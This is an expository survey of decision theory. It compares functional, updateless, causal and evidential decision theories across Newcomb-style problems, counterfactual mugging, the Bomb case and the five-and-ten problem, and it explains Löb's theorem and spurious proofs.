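FDT agrees with EDT in Newcomb's problem but with CDT in the smoking lesion problem. The lesion does not compute the agent's decision function, so the graph has no arrow from its output to the lesion or the cancer. Her probability of cancer is the same whether she sets the output to "smoke" or "abstain", so she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless call the smoking lesion problem badly confused and recommend that philosophers abandon it. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that worries the EDT agent would not exist. They prefer XOR blackmail. In this problem, a homeowner hears a rumour that she has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether she has them and forecasts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if she has no termites and will pay, or has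 termites and won't pay. Once she has the letter, paying proves that she has no termites, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying doesn't get rid of termites. The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here, because the agent would pay even if she knew everything about her own motives.

FDT disagrees with both CDT and EDT in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. For her, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. An EDT agent conditions on having already arrived, so she expects paying only to leave her $1,000 poorer. Neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver usually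 leaves them both behind.

An FDT agent who has reached the city intervenes on what her function outputs when she is in the city, and the driver's judgment depends on that output too. If the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't, her expected payoffs are:

- Pay: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −$990,000

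So she pays, although she can see that she is already safe. The calculation still includes the possibility of being left in the desert, which her observation has ruled out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In that version, the predictor puts in the $1,000,000 only if it forecasts that the agent will leave the $1,000 even when she sees that both boxes are full. An FDT agent takes one box there as well. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these people are reacting to how the stories are told, or to the feeling that it is wrong to cheat someone who saved your life.

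### Which problems are fair?

All of this supports FDT only if success in these problems is a good measure of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair only if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does or would do in that problem. This rules out a predictor that scans an agent's brain and fines her for following CDT, as well as one that pays people for what they would do in some other problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

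"Functional Decision Theory: A New Theory of Instrumental Rationality" acknowledges that it can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while others may not. This looks unfair, but the paper's informal definition doesn't clearly exclude it, because the punishment depends only on what people do.

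Schwarz thinks the trouble is that "depends" can be read in different ways. A causal decision theorist can say that the payoff in Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control, so the problem isn't fair. A defender of EDT can take "depends" to mean evidential dependence, and on that reading EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz sees a reading on which FDT wins in many fair problems, but he considers it tailored to FDT.

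Schwarz also asks whether we should compare agents' outcomes from before or after they are blackmailed. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to publish a secret, which would cost the agent $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer sends the letter only after predicting that she will pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Being someone who would refuse therefore costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for being someone who would pay. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter. Schwarz calls this insane, since for someone who has received the letter, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Among people who are being blackmailed, CDT agents do much better than FDT agents. He grants that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but says that an engineer could get the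 same benefit by building a CDT agent with a vengeful streak.

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, proposes another way to keep the benefit, which is to use CDT to evaluate character as well as acts. We can then say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act and that it is good to be the kind of person who cooperates. Demski, in a reply to MacAskill, says that this concedes too much. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a decision procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against CDT, but some causal decision theorists accept that the best theory may advise people to stop using it.

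### The Bomb case

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case in which FDT seems to tell an agent to kill herself to save $100. She must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated her, planning to put a bomb in Left only if it forecast that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts. It left a note explaining that it had forecast Right and so put a bomb in Left, and she can see the bomb. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict her again.

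CDT and EDT agents take Right, but on MacAskill's reading, an FDT agent takes Left. If her function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly also chose Left, so there is no bomb and she saves $100. This calculation favours Left unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill thinks that taking Left violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a principle he believes any decision theory should respect. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring her should take the act that brings her the most.

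Demski accepts the verdict and denies that it is bizarre. The case stipulates that people who would take Left almost never face a bomb, so he thinks we should judge the choice by the odds before the agent looked. He compares complaining about the bomb to losing a bet at excellent odds and then calling the bet irrational. The comparison is imperfect because a gambler can't withdraw her stake after the dice have fallen, whereas this agent can still pay $100 and live. Demski needs a further reason why the agent should act on the earlier odds when she knows there is a bomb, and UDT's supporters try to give one.

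In another reply to MacAskill, Dai points out that the case doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she takes Left. A real agent who sees a bomb can then tell that the predictor has made its one mistake, and she can take Right without affecting the prediction. In this version, FDT and UDT would agree with MacAskill that she should take Right.

If the simulated agent sees a bomb, the real one can't tell which of the two she is. Someone who cares only about herself could reason that her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation, and that Left will burn her if she is real, so she should take Right. Dai says UDT can't give this answer, because it works with preferences about how the whole world goes and can't represent a special concern for "me". He thinks this is acceptable for an AI but could be a defect in a theory for humans, who plausibly care about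 themselves in this way. Neal's argument that CDT can take one box also depends on what the agent cares about, because it requires the simulated participant to care about the real one.

### When do two things compute the same function?

FDT also needs a way to tell which objects compute the agent's function. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of an answer exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same there as it does here, the two calculators compute different functions. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, the calculators compute the same function and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks no further physical fact settles the matter. Whether Newcomb's predictor has computed the agent's function, and therefore what the agent ought to do, would then depend on how somebody chose to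 interpret the predictor's symbols.

A looser standard would count too many processes as computing the agent's decision function. On many accounts of computation, a physical process computes every function that we can map onto its states. Some process in the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice of boxes.

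Demski agrees that a good account has to rule this out, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. But he thinks we need such an account anyway. Many people believe that whether an organism is suffering depends on what its brain computes, and they too must assume that there is a fact about which computation is taking place. This is a fair reply to someone who holds that view of the mind, but others can reject both the view and FDT.

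MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice can change abruptly. A series of mechanisms for filling the box could start with something like a lesion and gradually become more like a predictor. Somewhere along the series, FDT must switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one, although the mechanism has hardly changed. Demski answers that all these theories have such abrupt changes, because a tiny change in expected utility can reverse which of two acts is better. This explains why a sharp switch need not be a fault, but it doesn't show how to find where the switch happens.

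### Supposing an output that the function doesn't return

The most serious gap in functional decision theory is in its graph. A function that returns "one box" for a given input does so in every possible world, so the supposition that it returns "both boxes" is a logical counterfactual. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) writes such a supposition as f(x) = c, where f is the agent's function and actually returns b in situation x.

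Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. They don't know how to define one, so their formula requires somebody to supply a graph that already shows what changes with the function's output. Statisticians have methods for inferring causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has an equivalent for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

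Schwarz expects it to be hard because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box is empty, contains $1,000,000 and contains a round square.

While the agent supposes the false output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her function doesn't return that output, so her probabilities also break the laws of probability. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an existing theorem, which derives expected utility from simpler rules about preference, also covers FDT, since Schwarz says that the theorem requires probabilities that obey these laws. He also asks whether FDT's advice in other problems would also change if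 we suppose that it gives different advice in this one. If so, an agent might choose an act because of benefits that come from a quite different decision.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by trying to picture the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because physics depends on mathematics, the world he pictures has no atoms, so it can't be used to compare choices of box. He regards FDT as more a "promissory note" than a theory until someone specifies which impossible worlds to consider.

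Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may turn out to be false, and people are fairly good at working out how others would have predicted them. The mathematical example helps only up to a point, because the mathematician doesn't yet know that the conjecture is false. An FDT agent who has finished deliberating knows what her function returns, but she must still be able to say what would have happened if it had returned something else.

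Schwarz suggests avoiding impossible suppositions. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who chooses a certain act in this problem, which is possible because such people exist. This works when a predictor has examined her, since it would have examined a different kind of person. It is less clear that it works when she plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact psychological twin in another room, because the twin might have stayed the same if she had been a different kind of person. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They found that she would still have to imagine that every predictor of her actual function makes forecasts as if that function behaved differently.

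Demski concedes that the lack of an account of logical counterfactuals would seem damning if some other theory could do without one. He thinks none can, because a CDT agent in a deterministic world also has to imagine acts that the laws of nature and her own program rule out. Schwarz disagrees, because most versions of CDT require only supposing that a particular event had gone differently at a particular time, and philosophers understand such suppositions fairly well.

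### A predictor that never models the agent

Even with a complete theory of logical counterfactuals, FDT might not take one box in every case where its supporters want it to. Neal asks what FDT recommends when the predictor only sorts people into categories, without computing the agent's decision function even roughly. MacAskill made the same point earlier with a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two.

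If FDT treats this as mere correlation, it takes both boxes. Neal says FDT then loses a major argument in its favour, because one-boxers can now ask FDT agents, as well as CDT agents, "why ain'cha rich?" Demski is willing to accept two-boxing with such weak predictors. He suggests that some cases are Newcomb problems for EDT but not for FDT. MacAskill replies that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

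Alternatively, FDT might still take one box because the predictor's data come from people who also had decision functions. An agent who imagines her function returning a different output could imagine some of those people choosing differently too. Neal calls this "a rather extravagant hypothetical". Demski offers a modest version in which a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children influences both their choices and the agent's, so if she chose differently, they might too.

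The result then depends on how the predictor uses its data. With the usual payoffs, an FDT agent takes one box if switching her output from two-boxing to one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. In the larger of Neal's two categories, only 5% of people take one box. If another 10% switched along with her, a predictor that follows the majority would still forecast two-boxing, so she should take both boxes. If the predictor instead picked people from the category at random and forecast one-boxing for as many as actually take one box, the probability of a full box would rise by 0.1, so she should take one box.

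Neal thinks that FDT applies most clearly when the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts in detail. But he argues that such a simulation would be conscious, in which case CDT also takes one box and FDT is unnecessary. He leaves open whether a predictor could be too accurate to be relying on categories but not detailed enough to be conscious. That range may be narrow for human participants, but it is wider for simple computer programs, since we need not suppose that even an exact copy of one is conscious.

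## Why would anyone pay in counterfactual mugging?

An agent who takes one box usually leaves with $1,000,000, and a hitchhiker who would pay the driver usually gets out of the desert alive. Both give up $1,000 but are better off for being willing to. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who pays knows when she hands over the money that she will get nothing back.

### A coin that has already landed

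Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines a predictor that tells an agent it has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, but only if it had forecast that she would pay on tails. The predictor is completely honest and can work out what she would have done.

Nesov removes several easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet the predictor again, so she has no use for a reputation. She hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so she hasn't committed to paying. Nesov adds in a postscript that the coin is deterministic. Some physicists believe that reality has many branches in which quantum events turn out differently, but this coin lands tails in almost all of them, so the agent can't justify paying by saying that she receives $10,000 in half of the branches.

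After seeing tails, CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay, because they value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. Paying doesn't cause anything good to happen. It is strong evidence about what the predictor would have forecast on heads, and this kind of evidence leads an EDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But the forecast affects the payoff only if the coin landed heads, and the EDT agent has already conditioned on tails.

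The calculation comes out differently before the toss:

- Pay if asked: 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950
- Refuse if asked: $0

### Choosing by the prior

A UDT agent uses the second calculation even after she has seen tails. She chooses the policy

π* = argmax over π of Σ p(S) × u(π, S),

where p(S) is the prior probability of state S, and u(π, S) is the utility of following policy π if S is the true state, including whatever predictors do because she follows π. She then does what π* prescribes for her observation. Here the states are heads and tails, and the policy that pays when asked has the higher value, so she pays. FDT gives the same answer, because it also keeps the possibility that the observation has ruled out.

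*Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this by writing the problem as a short program that takes the coin as its input. The agent starts with $100. Dai's predictor asks for the money on heads, but the sides are swapped here to match Nesov's version. On tails, the program runs the agent's decision procedure and subtracts $100 if she decides to pay. On heads, it runs the predictor's forecast of that procedure and adds $10,000 if the forecast is that she would pay. Paying leaves her with $0 on tails and $10,100 on heads, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves her with $100 either way. Dai's agent can ignore a run of the program only if her output doesn't affect it. Her output affects the heads run through the forecast, so she counts that run when deciding whether to pay.

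Even if the forecast is imperfect, paying has the higher expected value if it raises the probability of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point, since 0.5 × 10,000 × 0.01 equals 0.5 × 100.

An updateless agent still uses what she sees, and in an example from Dai she uses it just as a Bayesian would. Balls are drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. Under the policy with the best average score, she states one half for the first ball and, if it is red, four ninths for the second. She uses her observations to determine which part of the policy to apply. She departs from ordinary updating only when her act in one situation affects what happens in another.

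### An act or a whole policy

Dai's first version of UDT, now known as UDT 1.0, did not actually choose a policy. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the formulas for this version and its successor:

UDT 1.0: after observing X, return the act Y that maximizes Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT 1.1: find the policy f that maximizes Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)

E is a full history of everything the agent cares about, and U(E) is the utility of that history. M is the probability that E would happen if the agent returned Y on observing X or, in the second formula, if it followed f. Both versions use prior probabilities. UDT 1.0 considers one act at a time, for the observation the agent has received, while UDT 1.1 considers complete policies.

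Both versions pay in counterfactual mugging, where the agent has only one decision to make. Dai found a simple case where the two versions differ. A predictor copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

A UDT 1.0 agent who sees the number 1 has to ask what copy 2 would do if she chose A. If she thinks copy 2 would also choose A, then by symmetry it would match her on B too, and both acts are worth $0. If she thinks it would do the opposite, both acts are worth $10. Either way she is indifferent and might as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares four policies: A for both numbers, B for both, A for 1 and B for 2, or B for 1 and A for 2. The last two each earn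 $10. As long as both copies break this tie in the same way, they follow the same policy, so one chooses A and the other chooses B.

*UDT1.01*, the first post in a 2024 series on making UDT computable, compares this to a game in which the players are the same agent in different situations. They all want the same outcome, but the group can do badly even when each player makes the best choice given what the others do. Choosing one policy for all the players avoids this.

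UDT also takes an enormous amount of computation. Suppose an agent makes one of two observations and then takes one of two acts, and does this ten times. Counting each possible sequence of observations separately, she can find herself in 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different situations, so she has 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies to compare. A prior that covers every way the world might respond to each policy would be larger still. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation, but a realistic embedded agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that her earlier self had never considered.

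### When a secret is worth keeping

Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they say is equivalent to counterfactual mugging, but without the unrealistic offer that sometimes makes people suspect the problem is just a trick. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is Low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is High.

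Bob does best by stating his true belief. If he thinks the probability of High is q and states p, his expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. Alice wants him to state a low number. Bob is good at working out how she thinks, but he can't see her face. They play only once.

Alice draws a Low card. If she shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing, which is the best possible result. If she hides it, she may lose 25 cents. But if she is someone who shows Low cards, Bob will know that any card she hides is High. Her losses under each policy are:

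| Policy | Card is Low | Card is High | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hide | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |
| Show Low, hide High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Hide Low, show High | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Always show | 0 | $1 | 50¢ |

Hiding a Low card is like paying on tails. It costs Alice 25 cents and saves her 75 cents in the case where she draws a High card, which she can see didn't happen. A UDT agent hides the Low card. An agent who considers only the card in her hand shows it, so she can't keep a High card secret when she draws one.

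*UDT1.01* gives a real-life example. When Garrabrant plays a party game in which some players are secretly werewolves, he refuses to answer questions about which side he is on, even when he is an innocent villager. If he answered only when innocent, his silence would reveal that he was a werewolf. People who play repeatedly have an ordinary reason to refuse even when innocent, because their friends will remember how they behaved last time. Alice plays only once, so her only reason is the one UDT gives.

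### Wanting to bind oneself

The main argument for paying starts with what a refuser would want if she learned about the game before the coin toss. Nesov suggests a contract in which she agrees to lose $1,000 to a third party if she refuses the predictor. On tails, refusing would then cost more than paying, so even a CDT agent would pay. The predictor would foresee this and give her $10,000 on heads. By her own calculation, the contract is worth $4,950.

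*Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry, therefore calls CDT and EDT dynamically inconsistent here, because agents that follow them refuse to pay when asked, even though beforehand they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay. Such an agent, if it could rewrite its own program, would have a reason to change it so that it pays. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite its program or sign a contract.

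The argument needs a qualification for CDT, because what a CDT agent would commit to depends on when she commits and how the predictor makes its forecast. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point this out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. In one version of Newcomb's problem they describe, the predictor examined the agent's DNA at birth. She can't influence that forecast afterwards, so CDT recommends two-boxing. In counterfactual mugging too, a CDT agent would pay for a contract only if signing it would affect the forecast.

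A refuser can also accept that she would have signed but deny that she should pay now, because she never had the chance to sign. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory along these lines in 2004, in response to cases where it leads agents to disaster through a series of choices. They argued that it doesn't count against a rule if the rule leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues that this claim has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

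Supporters of paying say that the agent doesn't need an outside device to bind her. One reader of Nesov's post put it this way: if she wants to be someone who pays when asked, she had better pay when somebody asks. Nobody can follow a policy of paying and also refuse, but this argument assumes that she still wants to be that kind of person after the coin has landed. The refuser wanted to be that kind of person before the toss because she might have gained $10,000, and she now knows that she won't.

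Another reader tried to make paying seem natural with a lottery story. Only two tickets are left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with $100 of his own money. It loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Most people would probably feel they owed Bob the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Other readers replied that you will still be Bob's neighbour and will want favours from him in future. It also isn't clear that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. Without these differences from counterfactual mugging, the story is much less persuasive.

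### The world that did not happen

The case against paying is that the agent would benefit only in a world where the coin landed heads, and it knows that there is no such world. This is why someone can take one box in Newcomb's problem and pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but refuse to pay the mugger. *UDT1.01* distinguishes the hitchhiker's decision to pay, which affects whether the driver rescued her and so affects her own past, from a decision to pay the mugger, which affects only what happens if the coin lands heads.

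Payers do better on average, but this is a weak argument for paying, because the average includes the heads cases and whether the agent should count those is the point in dispute. Defenders of UDT can answer that we study decision theory to guide choices we haven't yet faced. Someone thinking about the problem in advance should count both sides of the coin, and can see that paying is the better plan. This is a good reason to adopt the policy now if we expect to face such problems, but a weaker one for an agent who has never thought about the matter and is already looking at tails. As *Disentangling Four Motivations for Acting in Accordance with UDT* (2023) observes, acting updatelessly means doing something that is, to a first approximation, bad from one's current perspective, so anyone who isn't already a UDT agent needs a reason to do it.

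An agent might pay because she still cares about the heads world, even after seeing tails. Dai's agent has preferences about how several programs run, and the theory doesn't make her stop caring about a program when she learns that she isn't in it. In a passage that *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes, Garrabrant says that every argument for expected utility he knows of assumes that an agent who makes an observation stops caring about worlds where it went differently. He considers this a mistake. But people who do stop caring about those worlds aren't obviously confused, and UDT gives them no reason to pay based on what they want now.

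Whether UDT recommends paying also depends on which predictors the agent expected to meet. A reader of Nesov's post invented a rival predictor that gives $10,000 to people who would have refused the mugger. Suppose the prior probability is p for meeting the rival and 1 − p for meeting the mugger. Payers then expect (1 − p) × $4,950 and refusers expect p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. A UDT agent must still count the rival after meeting the mugger, for the same reason that she must still count heads after seeing the coin land tails. She can justify paying only by saying that she had no reason to think the rival was nearly as likely as the mugger.

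### A mugging on both sides of the coin

Chris Leong and a writer known as cousin_it independently came up with a variant in which agents who pay do better however the coin lands. In the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, the predictor tosses a coin, tells the agent the result and asks her for $100 either way. It then gives her $10,000 if it predicted she would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

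| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Whichever way the coin lands, an agent who always pays gets $9,900 and one who never pays gets nothing. This comparison doesn't average over worlds that don't exist, so the refuser can't repeat her earlier objection. Yet her usual reasoning still leads her to refuse. If the coin landed heads, keeping her $100 leaves her $100 richer, whatever she would have done on tails. She reasons the same way on tails, and the predictor forecasts both refusals.

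Choosing a policy instead of an act doesn't help her if she chooses it after the toss for its payoff on the side that came up. If she sees heads, the best policy is to pay only on tails, which would earn her $10,000. If she sees tails, the best policy is to pay only on heads. She therefore refuses whichever side comes up, and gets nothing.

*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* raises the stakes by having the predictor ask for $1 and do $1,000,000 of damage to the agent if it forecast that she would have refused if the coin had landed the other way. One reader replied that he would refuse, because his other self doesn't exist and so nobody can punish him for what that self does. Another pointed out that the predictor would have forecast exactly this reply, and that the damage would be real.

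This shows that an agent can lose real money by ignoring what she would have done if the coin had landed differently. It doesn't show that she should pay in Nesov's problem, because in the symmetric version she can pay in order to gain money herself. Suppose she expects to make the same choice whether the coin lands heads or tails, since the coin gives her no reason to choose differently. For an EDT agent, paying on heads is then evidence that the predictor forecast payment on tails, and therefore that she is about to receive $10,000. An FDT agent can reach the same result if she thinks that a single function determines both choices. Neither agent has to care about anyone in the world that didn't happen. In Nesov's problem, paying brings no money into the actual world on any of these theories, so an agent can consistently refuse there and still pay in the symmetric version.

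Leong has suggested charging $200 on tails and $100 on heads, so that the agent can't assume she would make the same choice however the coin lands, which makes it harder to treat paying as evidence about her other choice. She then has more reason to consider the two choices together, but she is still rewarded for doing so in the actual world.

### Can a causal decision theorist pay?

Neal argued that a CDT agent should take one box if she might be the predictor's simulation. The same reasoning can lead her to pay the mugger. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast by simulating how she responds when asked for $100, and runs the simulation only when the coin lands heads. When she is told that the coin landed tails, she could be the real agent after tails or the simulated one after heads. If she gives each a probability of one half, the expected gain from paying is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100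 = $4,950. The calculation is the same as before the toss, but now her choice causes the outcome in both cases. The argument requires her to care about the real agent even if she is the simulation, and to doubt that the coin landed tails. That doubt doesn't fit well with Nesov's stipulation that the predictor is honest.

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT, combined with suitable beliefs about where the agent is in the world, can always reproduce the policy that was best in advance. In their model, the agent chooses a probability for each act, and other parts of the world respond to those probabilities. A function F describes each response. For instance, F could give the probability that a predictor fills the box when the agent takes one box with probability p.

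The first step is to find a set of simulations that would produce the same responses as the predictor. A predictor with 75% accuracy behaves as if it simulated the agent half the time and guessed at random otherwise. There is one copy of the agent when the predictor guesses and two when it simulates her. If the agent divides her confidence according to the expected number of copies, a rule known as generalised thirding, her probability of being a simulation is one third. CDT then recommends one-boxing, which was also the best policy in advance.

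A harder example involves twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Theodora wakes twice, with no memory of the first time, and has to cooperate on both occasions for it to count as cooperation. If her sister Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

This is what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. There are six simulations over the two wakings and one real Dorothea, so she should think there is a one in seven chance that she is the real one.

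An exact model of this kind exists only when F is a certain type of polynomial. If F is merely continuous, Cooper and colleagues can approximate it with a series of simulation models whose best policies approach those of the original problem. If F is differentiable, they can assign the beliefs directly, and CDT then allows every policy that was best in advance. CDT may also allow other policies, so the agent might not follow one that was best in advance.

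The approach fails when a tiny change in the agent's probabilities can make the response jump. For some problems of this kind, Cooper and colleagues show that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes CDT always compatible with the best policy. UDT has no such restriction, because it evaluates the policy directly. Even where the approach works, it gives an agent a reason to pay only if she accepts the altered beliefs. If she is certain that she is the real agent and that the coin landed tails, she should still keep her $100 under CDT.

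## How can an agent that knows its own program choose $5 over $10?

In Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, the theories disagree because a predictor responds to what the agent would do. The five-and-ten problem has no predictor. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and everyone agrees that if it wants as much money as possible, it should take the $10. Yet some natural ways of programming an agent that knows its own program make it take the $5.

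### Dividing by zero

An EDT agent works out what an act is worth by conditioning on it. The probability of result B given act A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

Suppose the agent has studied its own program and is certain that it will take the $5. The probability that it takes the $10 is then 0, and so is the probability that it takes the $10 and gets $10. The formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that any agent that knows what it will do has the same problem. An agent that is certain to take the $10 can't calculate what it would get by taking the $5.

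An agent might avoid this difficulty by using proofs. It can prove "If I take the $10, I get $10" from the rules of the problem, whether or not it will take the $10. A proof-based agent searches for proofs of this kind and takes the action with the best proven result.

### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant describe a proof-based agent A and a universe U, which come to this:

```
A():
    search for a long time for a PA proof of any statement
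        "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
        where x is greater than y
    if the search succeeds, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U():
    if A() = 5, return 5
    if A() = 10, return 10
```

The numbers x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. PA is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can prove facts about programs because numbers can encode programs and their runs. Each program can refer to the other's code through the same kind of self-reference that lets an FDT agent's model include its own decision function.

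The agent takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more. PA easily proves that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10, but this proof doesn't stop the search, because x is less than y. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "PA proves P". Since numbers can also encode proofs, □P is itself a statement about numbers, and PA can reason about it. Löb's theorem is:

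If PA proves (□P → P), then PA proves P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Logicians also write this as □(□P → P) → □P. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, stresses that the condition is about what PA can prove about itself, not what we believe about PA.

Anyone who trusts PA believes "if P is provable in PA, then P is true" for every P. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only when it can also prove P. When P is 0 = 1, proving the statement amounts to proving that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

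The theorem matters for proof-based agents because proving a statement can lead them to act in a way that makes it true. Levine gives a benign example, FairBot, which cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If PA proves P, both programs find the proof they need and cooperate, so P is true. PA can prove this implication from their code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P, and both cooperate.

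### The proof that costs the agent $5

In the five-and-ten problem, the same kind of argument leads the agent to choose $5 over $10. Let P be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. The agent's search finds the proof. P has the right form, with x = 5 and y = 0, so A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, which makes the first half of P true.
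4. Since A returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. In logic, an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true whatever comes after "then", so the second half of P is true as well.
5. P is therefore true if PA proves it. PA can follow steps 1 to 4 by examining the two programs, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds this proof and takes the $5.

Step 2 ignores the possibility that a proof may exist but be too long for the agent to find in time. Andrew Critch developed a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Levine lists as an open problem how much longer the proof of P can be than the proof of □P → P. Solving it would tell us how long "long enough" is.

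The argument is valid and P is true. PA also proves that taking the $10 yields 10. This doesn't contradict P, because both statements are true of an agent that never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof spurious, meaning that it validly proves that an act has a bad result, but the statement it proves is true only because the agent will not take that act.

The agent misuses the proof. It needs a counterfactual about taking the $10, but the logical "if" in P only rules out the case where A returns 10 and U returns something other than 0. That case doesn't occur, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10.

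Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because the proof contains no error. A longer search only makes the agent more likely to find the proof. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees the result.

### Changing the order of the search

This agent takes the $5 if it finds a suitable proof and the $10 otherwise, an asymmetry that Demski and Garrabrant admit is slightly cheating. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what both acts pay and choose the act that pays more according to that proof. If it checked short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the straightforward proof is very short.

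A short proof can still be spurious, though. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, considers a universe that runs a long, complicated computation before paying out for the better act. A genuine proof has to work through that computation, but a spurious proof relies only on the agent not taking that act, so it may well be shorter and be found first.

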